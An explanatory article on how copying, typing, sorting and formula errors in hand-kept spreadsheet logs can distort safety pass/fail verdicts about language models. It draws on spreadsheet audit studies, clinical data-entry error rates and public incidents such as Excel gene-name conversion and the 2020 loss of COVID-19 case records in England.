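# How recording errors in ad hoc evaluation logs can distort safety conclusions about language models

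## What is an ad hoc evaluation log, and how does a safety verdict depend on it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A safety evaluation tests whether a model gives harmful answers, such as working instructions for a crime. In a simple version, testers send the model requests that it should refuse, read the answers and count the harmful ones. The count then informs decisions such as whether to release a product or hold it back for more work.

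Some safety evaluations are large and follow fixed rules. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, covers twelve hazard categories with more than 24,000 test requests per language, half of them private. A group of grading models checks each answer against a written standard. A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its answers violate that standard, and the lower grades depend on how it compares with a reference system.

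An ad hoc evaluation is an informal test without a fixed protocol or a maintained software pipeline. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, including which items to use, how to format the prompts and how to score the outputs. In an ad hoc evaluation, the testers decide many of these details as they go.

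The evaluation log, or log for short, is the record of the test. For each request, it holds the model and its settings, the answer, a label such as "safe" or "harmful", and any notes. In an ad hoc evaluation, someone usually fills it in by hand. Anyone who acts on the result without rereading the answers is relying on that person's copying, typing and arithmetic. People make mistakes in all three, and researchers have measured the error rates mainly in business, medicine and psychology.

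### How practitioners record their tests

Most of what is known about record-keeping comes from interviews with people who build products on language models. These people test for many things besides safety, so their habits are only indirect evidence about safety logs.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of informal evaluation. It draws on interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Twelve of them described starting with "vibe checks", unstructured trials in which a developer tries the system and forms an impression. Some of these trials leave a written record. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each out of ten in what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet". A data scientist generated answers under various prompts and settings,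 collected them in an Excel sheet and had users rate them. Only six of the 19 described documenting their methods for later use. The paper treats informal testing as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output is unpredictable and hard to score, and calls for better support for it. That position is reasonable, and since informal testing is likely to continue, the quality of its records matters more.

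Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners and found that test cases were often just a list of examples in a shared document. One participant described three developers who worked in sessions of an hour or two, sent about 100 queries in total and finalised the product's standing instructions once the results looked good. When a team needed figures to convince clients or managers, it put together a test set, labelled every output by hand and calculated a score.

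The largest survey is from Microsoft. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) combined 26 interviews with 332 survey responses, 182 of which concerned language models. Manual effort in evaluation was a problem for 76.6% of respondents, and 46.5% reported that their teams chose metrics ad hoc. Only 29.6% had adopted scheduled automated evaluations. These figures are rough because fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people emailed replied, all at one company. The published results also cover how teams evaluate rather than where they record the results, and a team that grades by hand can still have software that stores every answer.

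*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes teams at a large technology company that used one language model to grade the answers of two others. The grading was automatic, but people typically loaded the results into a spreadsheet with one row per prompt, sorted the rows by score and read those with the highest and lowest scores. The researchers, who work at Google, built their tool partly because spreadsheets handle long texts badly.

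Two companies have published what they ask safety testers to record when red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's outside testers usually document their findings in a specific format. It commonly includes the prompt and the model's answer, the category of the problem, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how the tester arrived at that level.

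Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* calls a shared Excel spreadsheet "often the simplest method" of recording results. Its suggested fields include the date, the prompt, an identifier if one is available, and "a description or screenshot of the output". A screenshot preserves at least the visible part of the answer, whereas a description preserves only the tester's account of it, so nobody can later check a label against the model's own words. Microsoft also warns readers not to treat individual examples as a measure of how common a harm is. A red-teaming log can leave out hundreds of unsuccessful attempts, but they must be recorded if the log will be used to calculate a percentage.

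Nobody appears to have measured how common hand-kept logs are in safety evaluation, partly because access is limited. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews instead of direct observation because companies often do this work in confidential settings, and only three of its 22 participants came from industry. Published reports also leave out details. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of 228 red-teaming works, 38 of them manual, notes that some reports mention red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) calls the reporting of AI evaluations inconsistent and incomplete, and proposes a common file format. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute that ran until March 2026, describes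 consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". It is safe to conclude that people keep such logs and that a major vendor recommends a spreadsheet for the purpose, but how many release decisions rest on one is unknown.

### An example with 400 requests

Suppose a team is about to release a chatbot and sends 400 harmful requests to the model behind it. Before starting, the team sets a pass rule that allows harmful answers to at most 1% of the requests, or four out of 400. The model actually gives eight harmful answers, or 2%, so the correct verdict is fail.

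The 1% limit is invented, and it is lenient by AILuminate's standard. A limit of 0.1% would allow no harmful answers in a test of 400 requests. Some teams set no limit. One practitioner who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues had asked coworkers whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product, and got no answer.

The team's log is a spreadsheet with headings in row 1 and one request in each row below. Four of its 400 entries might look like this:

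| A: No. | B: Date | C: Model | D: Settings | E: Request | F: Answer | G: Label | H: Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov | version 2.1 | temperature 0.7 | Forge a prescription | Refuses | safe | |
| 2 | 3 Nov | version 2.1 | temperature 0.7 | Track a former partner's phone | Refuses, suggests a helpline | safe | |
| 137 | 4 Nov | version 2.1 | temperature 0.7 | Break into a stranger's email | Refuses at first, then gives working steps | harmful | Long answer |
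| 400 | 5 Nov | version 2.1 | temperature 0.7 | Write a threatening letter | Refuses | safe | |

Column F holds the pasted text of each answer, which is shortened in the table. Temperature, in column D, is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

Testers often change the details recorded in columns C and D. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) analysed 57 sessions from 2023 in which users of an internal company platform were refining prompts. Users changed the model or another setting at least once in 93% of the sessions, and the average session involved 3.6 different models. The researchers had picked long sessions with many edits, and the users were not running safety tests, so these rates do not apply directly to safety testing. The platform stored the model and settings with every prompt, but someone who keeps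 a log by hand has to remember to enter each change. If they forget to record a change of model, the following rows attribute the new model's answers to the old one.

To the right of the table, three formulas produce the result:

```
J1:  =COUNTIF(G2:G401,"harmful")      gives 8
J2:  =J1/COUNTA(G2:G401)              gives 0.02, or 2%
J3:  =IF(J2<=0.01,"pass","fail")      gives fail
```

The formula in J1 counts the cells in the label column that contain the word "harmful". J2 divides that count by the number of non-empty label cells, and J3 applies the pass rule.

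### From the model's answer to the report

The model's answer to request 137 opens with a polite refusal and then, two paragraphs down, explains how to get into the account. The transcript is the complete text of the request and the answer. To log the answer, a tester selects it in the chat window, copies it and pastes it into cell F138. If the selection stops after the first paragraph, the cell contains only the refusal.

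A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, then labels the answer. Here a colleague reads the answer in F138, decides that it is harmful and types "harmful" into G138. The formulas use only this label, not the answer itself. The label adds one to the count in J1, J2 converts the count to 2%, and J3 converts the percentage to a fail. Finally, somebody writes "2% harmful, fail" in a report or a message to whoever decides about the release.

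Each of these transfers discards information. An answer of several hundred words becomes one label, 400 labels become one percentage, and the percentage becomes either "pass" or "fail". Summaries are meant to do this, but it also means that an early mistake can't be seen in the later results. If four of the eight harmful answers are labelled "safe", J1 gives 4, J2 gives exactly 1% and J3 gives a pass. A manager who reads "1% harmful, pass" would see the same result from a correct log of a safer model. This is a false pass, a pass that the correct record would not have given. A false fail is a fail where the correct record would have given a pass.

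The last step, from the spreadsheet into prose, is as prone to error as the others, and research on this subject contains an example. Nahar and colleagues found that 76.6% of survey respondents reported manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues, citing that survey, write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, which mistakes a share of respondents for a share of effort.

### What counts as a recording error

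A recording error is a difference between what happened in the test and what the log or its summary shows. Examples include the cut-off paste in F138, a label in the wrong row, an unrecorded change of model, and a formula that stops at row 400 instead of row 401. This definition excludes other causes of a wrong verdict, which can occur even when the log is perfect.

A safety verdict can be wrong even when every cell in the log is correct, if the evaluator sends too few requests. A model that answers harmfully 2% of the time in the long run averages eight harmful answers per 400 requests, but the number varies from batch to batch. By the binomial formula, which treats each request as an independent draw, the model gives four or fewer, and so passes, about one time in ten. The remedy is a larger test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points evaluators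 to power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

The requests may also be the wrong ones. If all 400 are so blunt that almost any model would refuse them, a pass is weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond to a user who disguises the same request. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

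A grader may also read a complete and accurate copy of an answer and wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Software graders do this too. Some of the Microsoft engineers called theirs "flaky" for judging similar answers differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guide covers all three of these problems, but mainly for tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of whether they refuse.

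Misjudgements and recording errors are hard to tell apart in the log. A grader who believes that answer 137 is harmless types "safe", but so does a grader who believes it is harmful and slips or is looking at the row above. Someone who rereads the transcript can see that the label is wrong, but not which kind of error produced it. The cause matters because a clearer definition of harm helps the first grader but not the second.

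Some errors are recording errors even though the grader did everything right. If the pasted text breaks off before the harmful part, a grader can reasonably mark it "safe", but the log will then misreport the model's full answer. If the connection to the model fails and returns nothing, a tester who enters "safe" because nothing harmful appeared has logged a test that never took place. When careful graders disagree about whether an answer is harmful, there may be no correct label. The grader still made a decision, though, and a cell that contains something else is a recording error whichever label one favours.

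## How often do people make mistakes when they record and calculate by hand?

Nobody appears to have measured how often recording errors occur in AI evaluation logs. The nearest evidence comes from business spreadsheets, where researchers have counted faulty formulas, and from clinical trials, where they have counted the values that staff entered wrongly into a database. The example log involves both kinds of work, with three formulas and 400 typed labels. Applying error rates from either field to a safety log is an extrapolation.

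### Building a spreadsheet from a known problem

In a laboratory study, participants build a spreadsheet from a written description of a problem. The researchers already know the solution, so they can find every error. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has run several such experiments and collected the results of many others. In *Hitting the Wall*, he asked 72 business students to work out a bid for building a wall. He kept the task simple because earlier experiments might have been too difficult. Errors appeared in 1.7% of the cells, an average of 0.4 per spreadsheet, but 38% of the spreadsheets had at least one.

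*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants working alone. The average cell error rate, which is the share of cells that contain an error, was 3.9%. Panko compares this with four large collections of code inspections, in which programmers read each other's work line by line and found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. He concludes that people make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial steps, whether they are writing, calculating or programming.

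The comparison is rough because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell take different amounts of work. The inspection counts also include only the errors that somebody noticed, so the programmers' true rates were higher. Even so, professionals do not seem to write much cleaner first drafts than students do. Their finished software is better because they test it. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites an estimate that errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines after several stages of testing. Someone who writes three formulas for a one-off log may well use the first draft without testing it.

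Experience may reduce errors less than one would expect. One experiment in Panko's 2000 summary compared undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it, and found no significant difference between them. The most experienced group had half the undergraduates' cell error rate, 1.1% against 2.2%, but it had only 17 members, so the experiment was too small to show that experience makes no difference.

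Some laboratory figures are much higher because they count mistakes that people went on to correct, so they do not measure the error rate in finished spreadsheets. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes three experiments that recorded errors as participants typed and found them in 11.3% to 21% of cells.

Powell and his coauthors, who work at Dartmouth College's business school, also warn against applying laboratory results to business. Laboratory spreadsheets are typically small, one person builds them quickly, and hardly anyone uses them afterwards. Working spreadsheets are often large, and teams build them over a long period and use them repeatedly, which gives people more chances to notice mistakes. An ad hoc evaluation log is closer to the laboratory spreadsheet in these respects. But counting the word "harmful" in a column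 is easier than turning a written problem into a financial model, so 3.9% may be too high for the formulas in a simple log.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

The best-known claim in this research, that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors, comes from field audits, which examine spreadsheets that organisations have built for their own work. A 2024 news item from the publisher Higher Education Press, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, presented the figure as a new finding by Pak-Lok Poon and his colleagues.

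*Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2024) is a literature review. The team searched 35 journals and magazines and eight conferences, selected 122 papers, and found more research on testing and debugging spreadsheets than on designing them. They did not audit any spreadsheets, so the 94% figure is not a result of their study. The introduction gives that figure as background, citing two earlier articles, one of them by Panko. It also refers only to "faults", which became "critical errors" in the headline.

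The number matches an average that Panko calculated from seven sources, which cover 88 spreadsheets in total. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG audited 45 of them. Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 more from the consultancy Mercer, and Butler on seven from the British tax agency. Hicks, Lukasik and Clermont contributed the other six. The table gives the results as Powell and colleagues reproduce them, and adds what Panko and others report about the methods.

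| Source | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Cell error rate | What the auditors counted or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | not reported | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | not reported | "Major" errors |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | Issues raised on first versions |
| Butler | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors that led to more tax |
| Clermont | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Irregularities that the developer accepted as errors |
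| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | 2.2% | Rebuilt the model in another language |
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Three people inspected the cells |
| All | 88 | 94% | 5.2% | |

The percentages correspond to 83 faulty spreadsheets out of 88. Panko's 2016 paper excludes Clermont's three spreadsheets and still reports errors in 94% of the remaining 85. The audits did not share a definition of an error, but several ignored small ones, so trivial faults alone do not explain the high percentage.

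The share of spreadsheets found to have errors depends heavily on which audits one includes. In 2000, Panko listed seven sets of audits covering 367 spreadsheets, of which 24% had errors. The largest set consisted of 273 small-business tax returns, in which the British tax agency counted only errors that increased the tax due and found them in 11%. Of the 54 spreadsheets audited from 1997 onwards, 91% had errors. Panko reasonably gives more weight to these later audits, because most of the older ones used methods that probably missed a majority of errors. Professional auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 said that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors.

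None of these collections was a random sample. The tax agency, for example, inspected in detail only the spreadsheets that seemed likely to contain significant errors. Some of the audited spreadsheets were also very large. The models in Lawrence and Lee's report averaged 2,182 unique formulas, which gives a developer far more opportunities for error than the three formulas in the example log.

### Why cell error rates differ

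A cell error rate takes some account of spreadsheet size, but the average of 5.2% is less reliable than the 94%. It comes from only 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from Lawrence and Lee's report. Powell and colleagues point out that the 6.9% in that report was the share of formulas that auditors had questions about. The auditors were also reading initial versions, which the developers later revised six times on average. Without these 30 spreadsheets, the average cell error rate for the remaining 13 falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, while the share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94% to 91%.

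The definition of an error can matter just as much. Clermont's audit covered 60,446 cells and marked 1,832 of them, or 3%, as errors. Only 241 of these, or 0.4% of all cells, produced a wrong number. Most of the others were practices that might cause trouble later, such as typing a fixed number into a formula.

An error rate also depends on how the auditor counts copied formulas. Suppose the tester added a column to the example log by writing a formula that turns each label into a 1 or a 0, then copying it down 400 rows. If the formula is faulty, an auditor could report 400 wrong formula cells out of 403, or one wrong formula out of four. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) met a version of this problem in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*. Their auditing software offered three definitions of a unique formula. Switching between them greatly changed the number of cells the software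 flagged as suspicious, but not the number of errors the auditors found.

Powell's group audited 50 working spreadsheets with a written procedure and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. Panko considers these lower figures incomplete. He notes that the auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, compared with about a week of one person's time in the audits that found error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) makes the same objection and adds that the group never suggested its method could find every error.

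Auditors of a working spreadsheet have no answer key, so their count is a minimum for whatever they define as an error. Laboratory studies can count every error, but their spreadsheets have had less use and correction than working ones. An error rate of 1% to 3% per distinct formula covers much of the evidence and is a reasonable working assumption for a log that nobody has tested, although the range does not come from AI evaluations.

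### The chance of at least one error

Suppose that each of *n* formulas has the same probability *e* of being wrong, and that an error in one formula makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a given formula is right is 1 − *e*, and the probability that all of them are right is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

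```
P(at least one error) = 1 - (1 - e)^n
```

| Distinct formulas | 1% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 78.2% |
| 150 | 77.9% | 99.0% |

Small cell error rates can lead to a large share of faulty spreadsheets because a spreadsheet can have many formulas. A spreadsheet with 2,182 formulas would have a 99% chance of containing an error even if each formula had only a 0.2% chance of being wrong. The 94% figure is therefore a poor guide to errors in a small log. For the three formulas in the example, the chance of at least one error is 3.0% at the lower rate and 8.7% at the higher one.

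The wall experiment is a rough test of the formula. The spreadsheets averaged 0.4 errors each, and 1.7% of cells contained errors, so the spreadsheets had about 24 cells on average. For that size, the formula predicts that 34% of spreadsheets will contain an error, close to the 38% that Panko found.

Independence is less plausible for working spreadsheets. A person who misunderstands one formula may repeat the misunderstanding in the next, and some authors are more careful than others. Clermont's three workbooks came from a single firm, and their cell error rates were 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. When errors cluster like this, a calculation that assumes independence overstates how many spreadsheets contain an error. For example, if half of all authors never made a mistake and the other half got 6% of their formulas wrong, the average error rate would be 3%. Among spreadsheets with 50 formulas, 48%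 would then contain an error, rather than the 78% in the table, though the faulty ones would contain more errors each.

Copying formulas is the clearest case of dependence, because every copy repeats any mistake in the original. So *n* should be the number of distinct formulas, not the number of cells. This calculation leaves out new errors that copying can introduce, such as a reference that shifts to the wrong row.

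### How many errors change the result

Not every spreadsheet error produces a wrong answer. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) measured how often errors do. Five volunteers from each of five organisations supplied one spreadsheet each. Two researchers independently audited every spreadsheet and combined their lists of possible problems. They then reviewed the combined list with the person who built the spreadsheet, corrected the confirmed errors one type at a time and recorded how much the affected number changed.

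The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117, fewer than a third, turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practices or not problems. This is another reason not to read Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% as an error rate. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, and one had 44.

Of the 117 errors, 70 changed at least one number and 47 changed none. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the 70. The change was below 10% for 47 of those 66 and above 100% for four. The largest dollar error was about $110 million.

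Correcting a formula often made no difference because the wrong cell it referred to held the same value as the right one. Something similar can happen in a log. If the formula in J1 of the example stopped one row too early, it would still count eight harmful answers because the label it missed is "safe".

These results support the objection that counting errors exaggerates the damage they do. The study may also overstate how many errors affected a decision, since the number that changed was often just the faulty cell. Many of the spreadsheets had hundreds or thousands of results and no obvious bottom line. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch for errors in the results they care about and leave harmless ones in place, and they report that few errors would have made a spreadsheet useless in its developer's view. They describe their conclusions as hypotheses for further research,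 and a study of 25 volunteers' spreadsheets cannot establish a general rate.

The reassurance is weaker for a safety log. In the example, the verdict depends directly on every label and all three formulas, so the spreadsheet has no unused cells where an error would be harmless. A wrong cell may still leave the verdict unchanged, depending on how close the count is to the limit.

The impact study itself contains a recording error. One sentence gives the total number of errors as 177, but the rows of the table add up to 117. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), a later paper on good spreadsheet practice, reports 177 errors, 79 of them with an effect, where the original table has 117 and 70. The misprint probably explains the 177, but the 79 has no obvious source in the original.

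### Typing 400 labels

Formula errors are only a small part of the risk in the example log, because a person fills in 400 labels by hand. Spreadsheet experiments are less informative about entering labels by hand. Panko observed in 2000 that participants rarely mistyped a number, but they entered a few dozen cells at most and were given the values.

Clinical research has better data, since trials depend on staff to transfer thousands of values from patients' files and paper forms. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and estimated an average error rate for each of four data processing methods. The last column applies those rates to the 400 labels in the example.

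| Method | What happens | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Expected errors in 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | A person reads a patient's file and extracts the facts that the study needs | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 26 |
| Optical scanning | Software reads the marks or characters on a paper form | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 3 |
| Single entry | One person types the values from a form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 1.2 |
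| Double entry | Two people type the same values, and someone resolves the differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 0.6 |

The narrow confidence intervals describe the uncertainty in the averages, not the spread between studies. Individual results ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 values, or 0.02% to almost 28%.

Record abstraction most resembles labelling a transcript, because both require someone to read free text, find the part that matters and reduce it to a table entry. The important detail can come late in a patient's file, as it does in answer 137. Single entry corresponds to the narrower task of typing marks into column G after the grader has marked each answer on paper.

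One of these rates is more than twenty times the other, so the estimate depends largely on which one we use for comparison. Labelling is likely to produce fewer errors than abstraction because a grader answers one question with two possible answers, and the text is in the next column. Someone abstracting a medical record may have to find dozens of facts, some missing or contradictory, across many pages. Many of the studies also date from when those records were on paper.

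Abstraction errors include misjudgements as well as recording errors. Researchers usually detect abstraction errors by having another person read the same file, and two readers can disagree about what it means. The 6.57% rate is therefore probably too high for recording errors alone, though it may be a fair guide to wrong labels from all causes when answers are long and the definition of harm is vague.

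Single entry is a better guide to pure slips, but its error rate could be too low for an ad hoc log, because clinical trial staff often type into a purpose-built form that rejects impossible values. An ordinary spreadsheet accepts any word in any row unless someone has set it up to check. Even at 0.29%, the calculated chance that at least one of the 400 labels is wrong is 69%. The chance of an error in the three formulas is only 3.0% to 8.7%, but a wrong formula can change the count by much more than a wrong label, which changes it by only one.

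The clinical rates also combine all types of error. An overall rate of 0.29% could come from graders recording harmful answers as safe, safe answers as harmful, or both. With only eight harmful answers among 400, the overall rate can be low even when the miss rate is high. If a grader mislabelled two of the eight harmful answers and nothing else, the overall error rate would be 0.5% and the miss rate 25%.

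## How do errors enter a log, and how do they reach the final count?

Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson published the best-known classification of spreadsheet errors in 1996, and Panko revised it in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). It separates quantitative errors, which make a result wrong, from qualitative errors, which leave the result correct for now but make a later mistake more likely. For example, typing the current number of requests, 400, into a formula is a qualitative error if the team may add more later. The classification divides quantitative errors into three types. A mechanical error is a slip, such as hitting the wrong key or clicking on the wrong cell. A logic error is a formula that does the wrong calculation, and an omission is something missing from the spreadsheet.

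In 82 spreadsheets that participants built for an experiment, 41% of the errors were mechanical, 28% were logic errors and 21% were omissions. Panko looked again at the mechanical errors and found that slightly more than half were lapses of memory rather than slips of the hand. Many of these lapses happened while participants were reading a series of costs in the written problem. A tester does something similar when they read a long answer and then have to find the right row for the label.

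The 1996 scheme mainly covered errors made by people who build spreadsheets, not by people who use them. It left out, for example, wrong data typed into a finished spreadsheet and numbers typed over formulas. These omissions matter because most of an evaluation log is typed or pasted data. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents from 1995 to 2026, attributing 35 to formulas and logic, 19 to data entry, and 17 to moving or rearranging data. The collection contains only failures that became public, mostly severe ones, so it shows how errors can happen but not how often. Nobody appears to have made a similar collection for AI evaluation logs.

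### Filling in a row

Each row in the example log starts with the date, the model and the settings. People usually copy the model version down the column instead of retyping it. When someone does this in Excel by dragging the corner of a cell whose text ends in a number, the program continues the series, so "version 2.1" is followed by "version 2.2" and "version 2.3". Over 400 rows the error is obvious, but a few rows can pass for a list of real releases. The opposite mistake is to keep copying the old name after switching to a new model. Either mistake can leave every row complete, with a believable version number.

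Filing a result under the wrong model distorts the rates for individual models, though not the total for the whole sheet. Suppose a log compares two versions of a model on 400 requests each, and the old version gives two harmful answers and the new one eight. If a tester files five of the new version's harmful answers under the old one, the new version's rate falls from 2% to 0.8% (three out of 395), and it wrongly passes. The old version's rate rises from 0.5% to 1.7% (seven out of 405), and it wrongly fails.

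Pasting an answer into the log can lose part of it. If a tester selects cell F138 and pastes an answer with several paragraphs, Excel usually puts each paragraph in its own row. The later paragraphs go into F139 and the cells below, where the tester's next answers overwrite them. For request 137, F138 would end up with only the opening refusal, which would be easy to miss as an error because refusals are ordinary entries in that column.

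The tester can also click on the wrong row. If the answer to request 137 goes into cell F139 and the tester continues from there, each later answer sits beside the wrong request. Someone skimming the sheet is unlikely to notice, because most of the answers are refusals, and "I can't help with that" fits almost any request. The number of harmful answers stays the same, but any breakdown by type of request is wrong. If the tester instead returns to the correct row for request 138, the new answer replaces the misplaced one, and if the misplaced answer was harmful, the log has one fewer harmful answer.

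Thorne and Collins describe two expensive cases of misaligned data. In 2003 a cut-and-paste mistake at the energy company TransAlta misaligned its bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, and the mistake cost the company $24 million. In 2026 a misplaced row in the file California used to distribute education money gave Sutter County about $105 million instead of the $25 million it was owed. The county noticed the overpayment and returned it. People are less likely to notice a shifted row in an evaluation log, because a misplaced "safe" label looks the same as a correct one.

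The last step is typing the label, and the effect of a typing error depends on the text that remains. A tester who drops the first two letters of "unsafe" has entered "safe", a valid label with the opposite meaning. A similar error occurred at the investment company Fidelity in 1995, when someone left out the minus sign in front of a $1.3 billion loss. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, which changed an estimate of the year's payout to investors by about $2.6 billion. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported a loss of about $92 million from one wrong date. No check caught either of these errors, though mistyped numbers may be rare.

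Other slips produce a word that doesn't exist, such as "unsfae". A formula that counts the word "unsafe" skips the misspelling, so the count of harmful answers drops by one. Misspelling "safe" doesn't change the count because the formula wasn't counting that word anyway. Careless typing therefore tends to make a model look safer when the formula counts only exact spellings of the harmful label, even if the typist is equally careless with both words.

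### When the software changes the text

If text entered in a spreadsheet looks like a date or a number, the program stores it as one without warning the user.

The best-documented cases of software altering recorded data come from biology. Some gene names resemble dates, and Excel converts them. For example, it changes SEPT2, the name of the gene Septin 2, to "2-Sep" (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*). Ziemann and colleagues used a program to search the Excel files accompanying papers in 18 journals, then checked the suspicious files by hand. They found converted names in 704 (19.6%) of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel.

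Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, searched a wider set of papers from 2014 to 2020 and found converted gene names in 3,436 of 11,117 (30.9%), with no decline after 2016 despite the publicity. Part of the increase came from a better search, which also looked for five-digit numbers. A spreadsheet stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, and a change of cell format can reveal that number. In their tests, Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names whether the user opened a text file, pasted the names or typed them. Five years earlier, Ziemann and colleagues had found that Google Sheets did not convert typed or pasted names, so a way of entering names that is safe in one version of a program may not be safe in the next. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed some of them; for example, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Excel now has a setting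 that turns off such conversions.

The software caused all of these corrupted names, but we don't know how many scientific conclusions they changed. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing the names, describes one way they could change a conclusion. Researchers often feed a gene list into software that looks up each name in a database of biological processes. The database has no entry for a date, so the gene drops out of the analysis. Neither survey checked whether this had altered a published finding. In 821 of Ziemann and colleagues' 987 affected files, other information could help a reader work out the original name, but the remaining 166 had none. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the errors hardly affect papers' conclusions. They answer that silent errors in large files are a symptom of relying too much on spreadsheets. That is a fair warning, but it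 isn't evidence that the conclusions were wrong.

Spreadsheets can automatically convert versions, identifiers and scores, though not labels such as "safe" and "harmful". If a tester enters a version as 2.10, the sheet stores the number 2.1 and merges the results of two different models. If a grader rates the severity of an answer as "3/5", the sheet stores a date in March or May, depending on the country settings. Dates in 2026 are stored as numbers above 46,000, so a formula that counts scores of 4 or more would include this moderate answer among the severe ones. The cell shows something like "05-Mar", which is easier to miss in a long column than in a short one.

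### Sorting, importing and leaving blanks

Sorting a completed log can put labels next to the wrong answers. A colleague who wants to read the harmful answers first might select the labels in column G and sort them alphabetically. If the colleague declines Excel's prompt to include the neighbouring columns, only the labels move. All eight "harmful" labels are then next to the first eight requests, regardless of how the model answered them.

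J1 still shows 8, the verdict is still fail, and the sheet looks tidier than before. But in a log that compares two models, the sort can reverse the verdicts. If the old version's 400 rows come first, with two harmful answers, and the new version's rows follow, with eight, the sort moves all ten "harmful" labels into the old version's rows, and the new version appears to have given no harmful answers.

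In April 2023, a partial sort spoiled a lottery in which Virginia's alcohol authority offered the chance to buy four rare whiskeys. Staff held four independent drawings and gave the entrants in each one random numbers to determine the winners (Virginia ABC, 2023). *Virginia lottery for rare whiskey sours, as flaw lets same people win* (WTOP, 2023) reported that the odds ranged from 1 in 48 to 1 in 739, yet two people won all four products and 50 won three. The authority had used Excel to sort more than 40,000 entries. "It sorted some of it and didn't sort some of the rest," its director of internal audit told the board (WHRO, 2023). A member of his division had witnessed the drawings. People noticed the error because the same names kept winning, but a column of safety labels has no equivalent pattern to reveal such an error.

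Rows can also disappear on the way into the spreadsheet. In October 2020, Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* disclosed that the daily figures had left out 15,841 positive cases between 25 September and 2 October. The agency attributed this to a technical issue in the process that loaded laboratory results into its reporting system. The PA news agency reported in the Strathspey Herald that an Excel file had reached its maximum size, after which an automated process could not add new names. Staff then split the data into smaller files.

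A daily total does not show how many cases are missing from it. The published figures kept appearing each day, and most of the missing cases belonged to the last few days, when a rise would have been most informative. In this case the data-loading failure explains the whole gap. The laboratory results were correct, and a written answer to a question in the UK Parliament confirmed that everyone who tested positive got their results on time. The failure harmed the official totals and contact tracing, which both depended on the list. The totals were too low for a week and then too high on 3 and 4 October, when the agency added the backlog. BreakingNews.ie's *'Shambolic' error causes 16,000 cases of Covid-19 to go unreported in England* reported potential delays of more than a week in contacting thousands of people who had been exposed to the virus.

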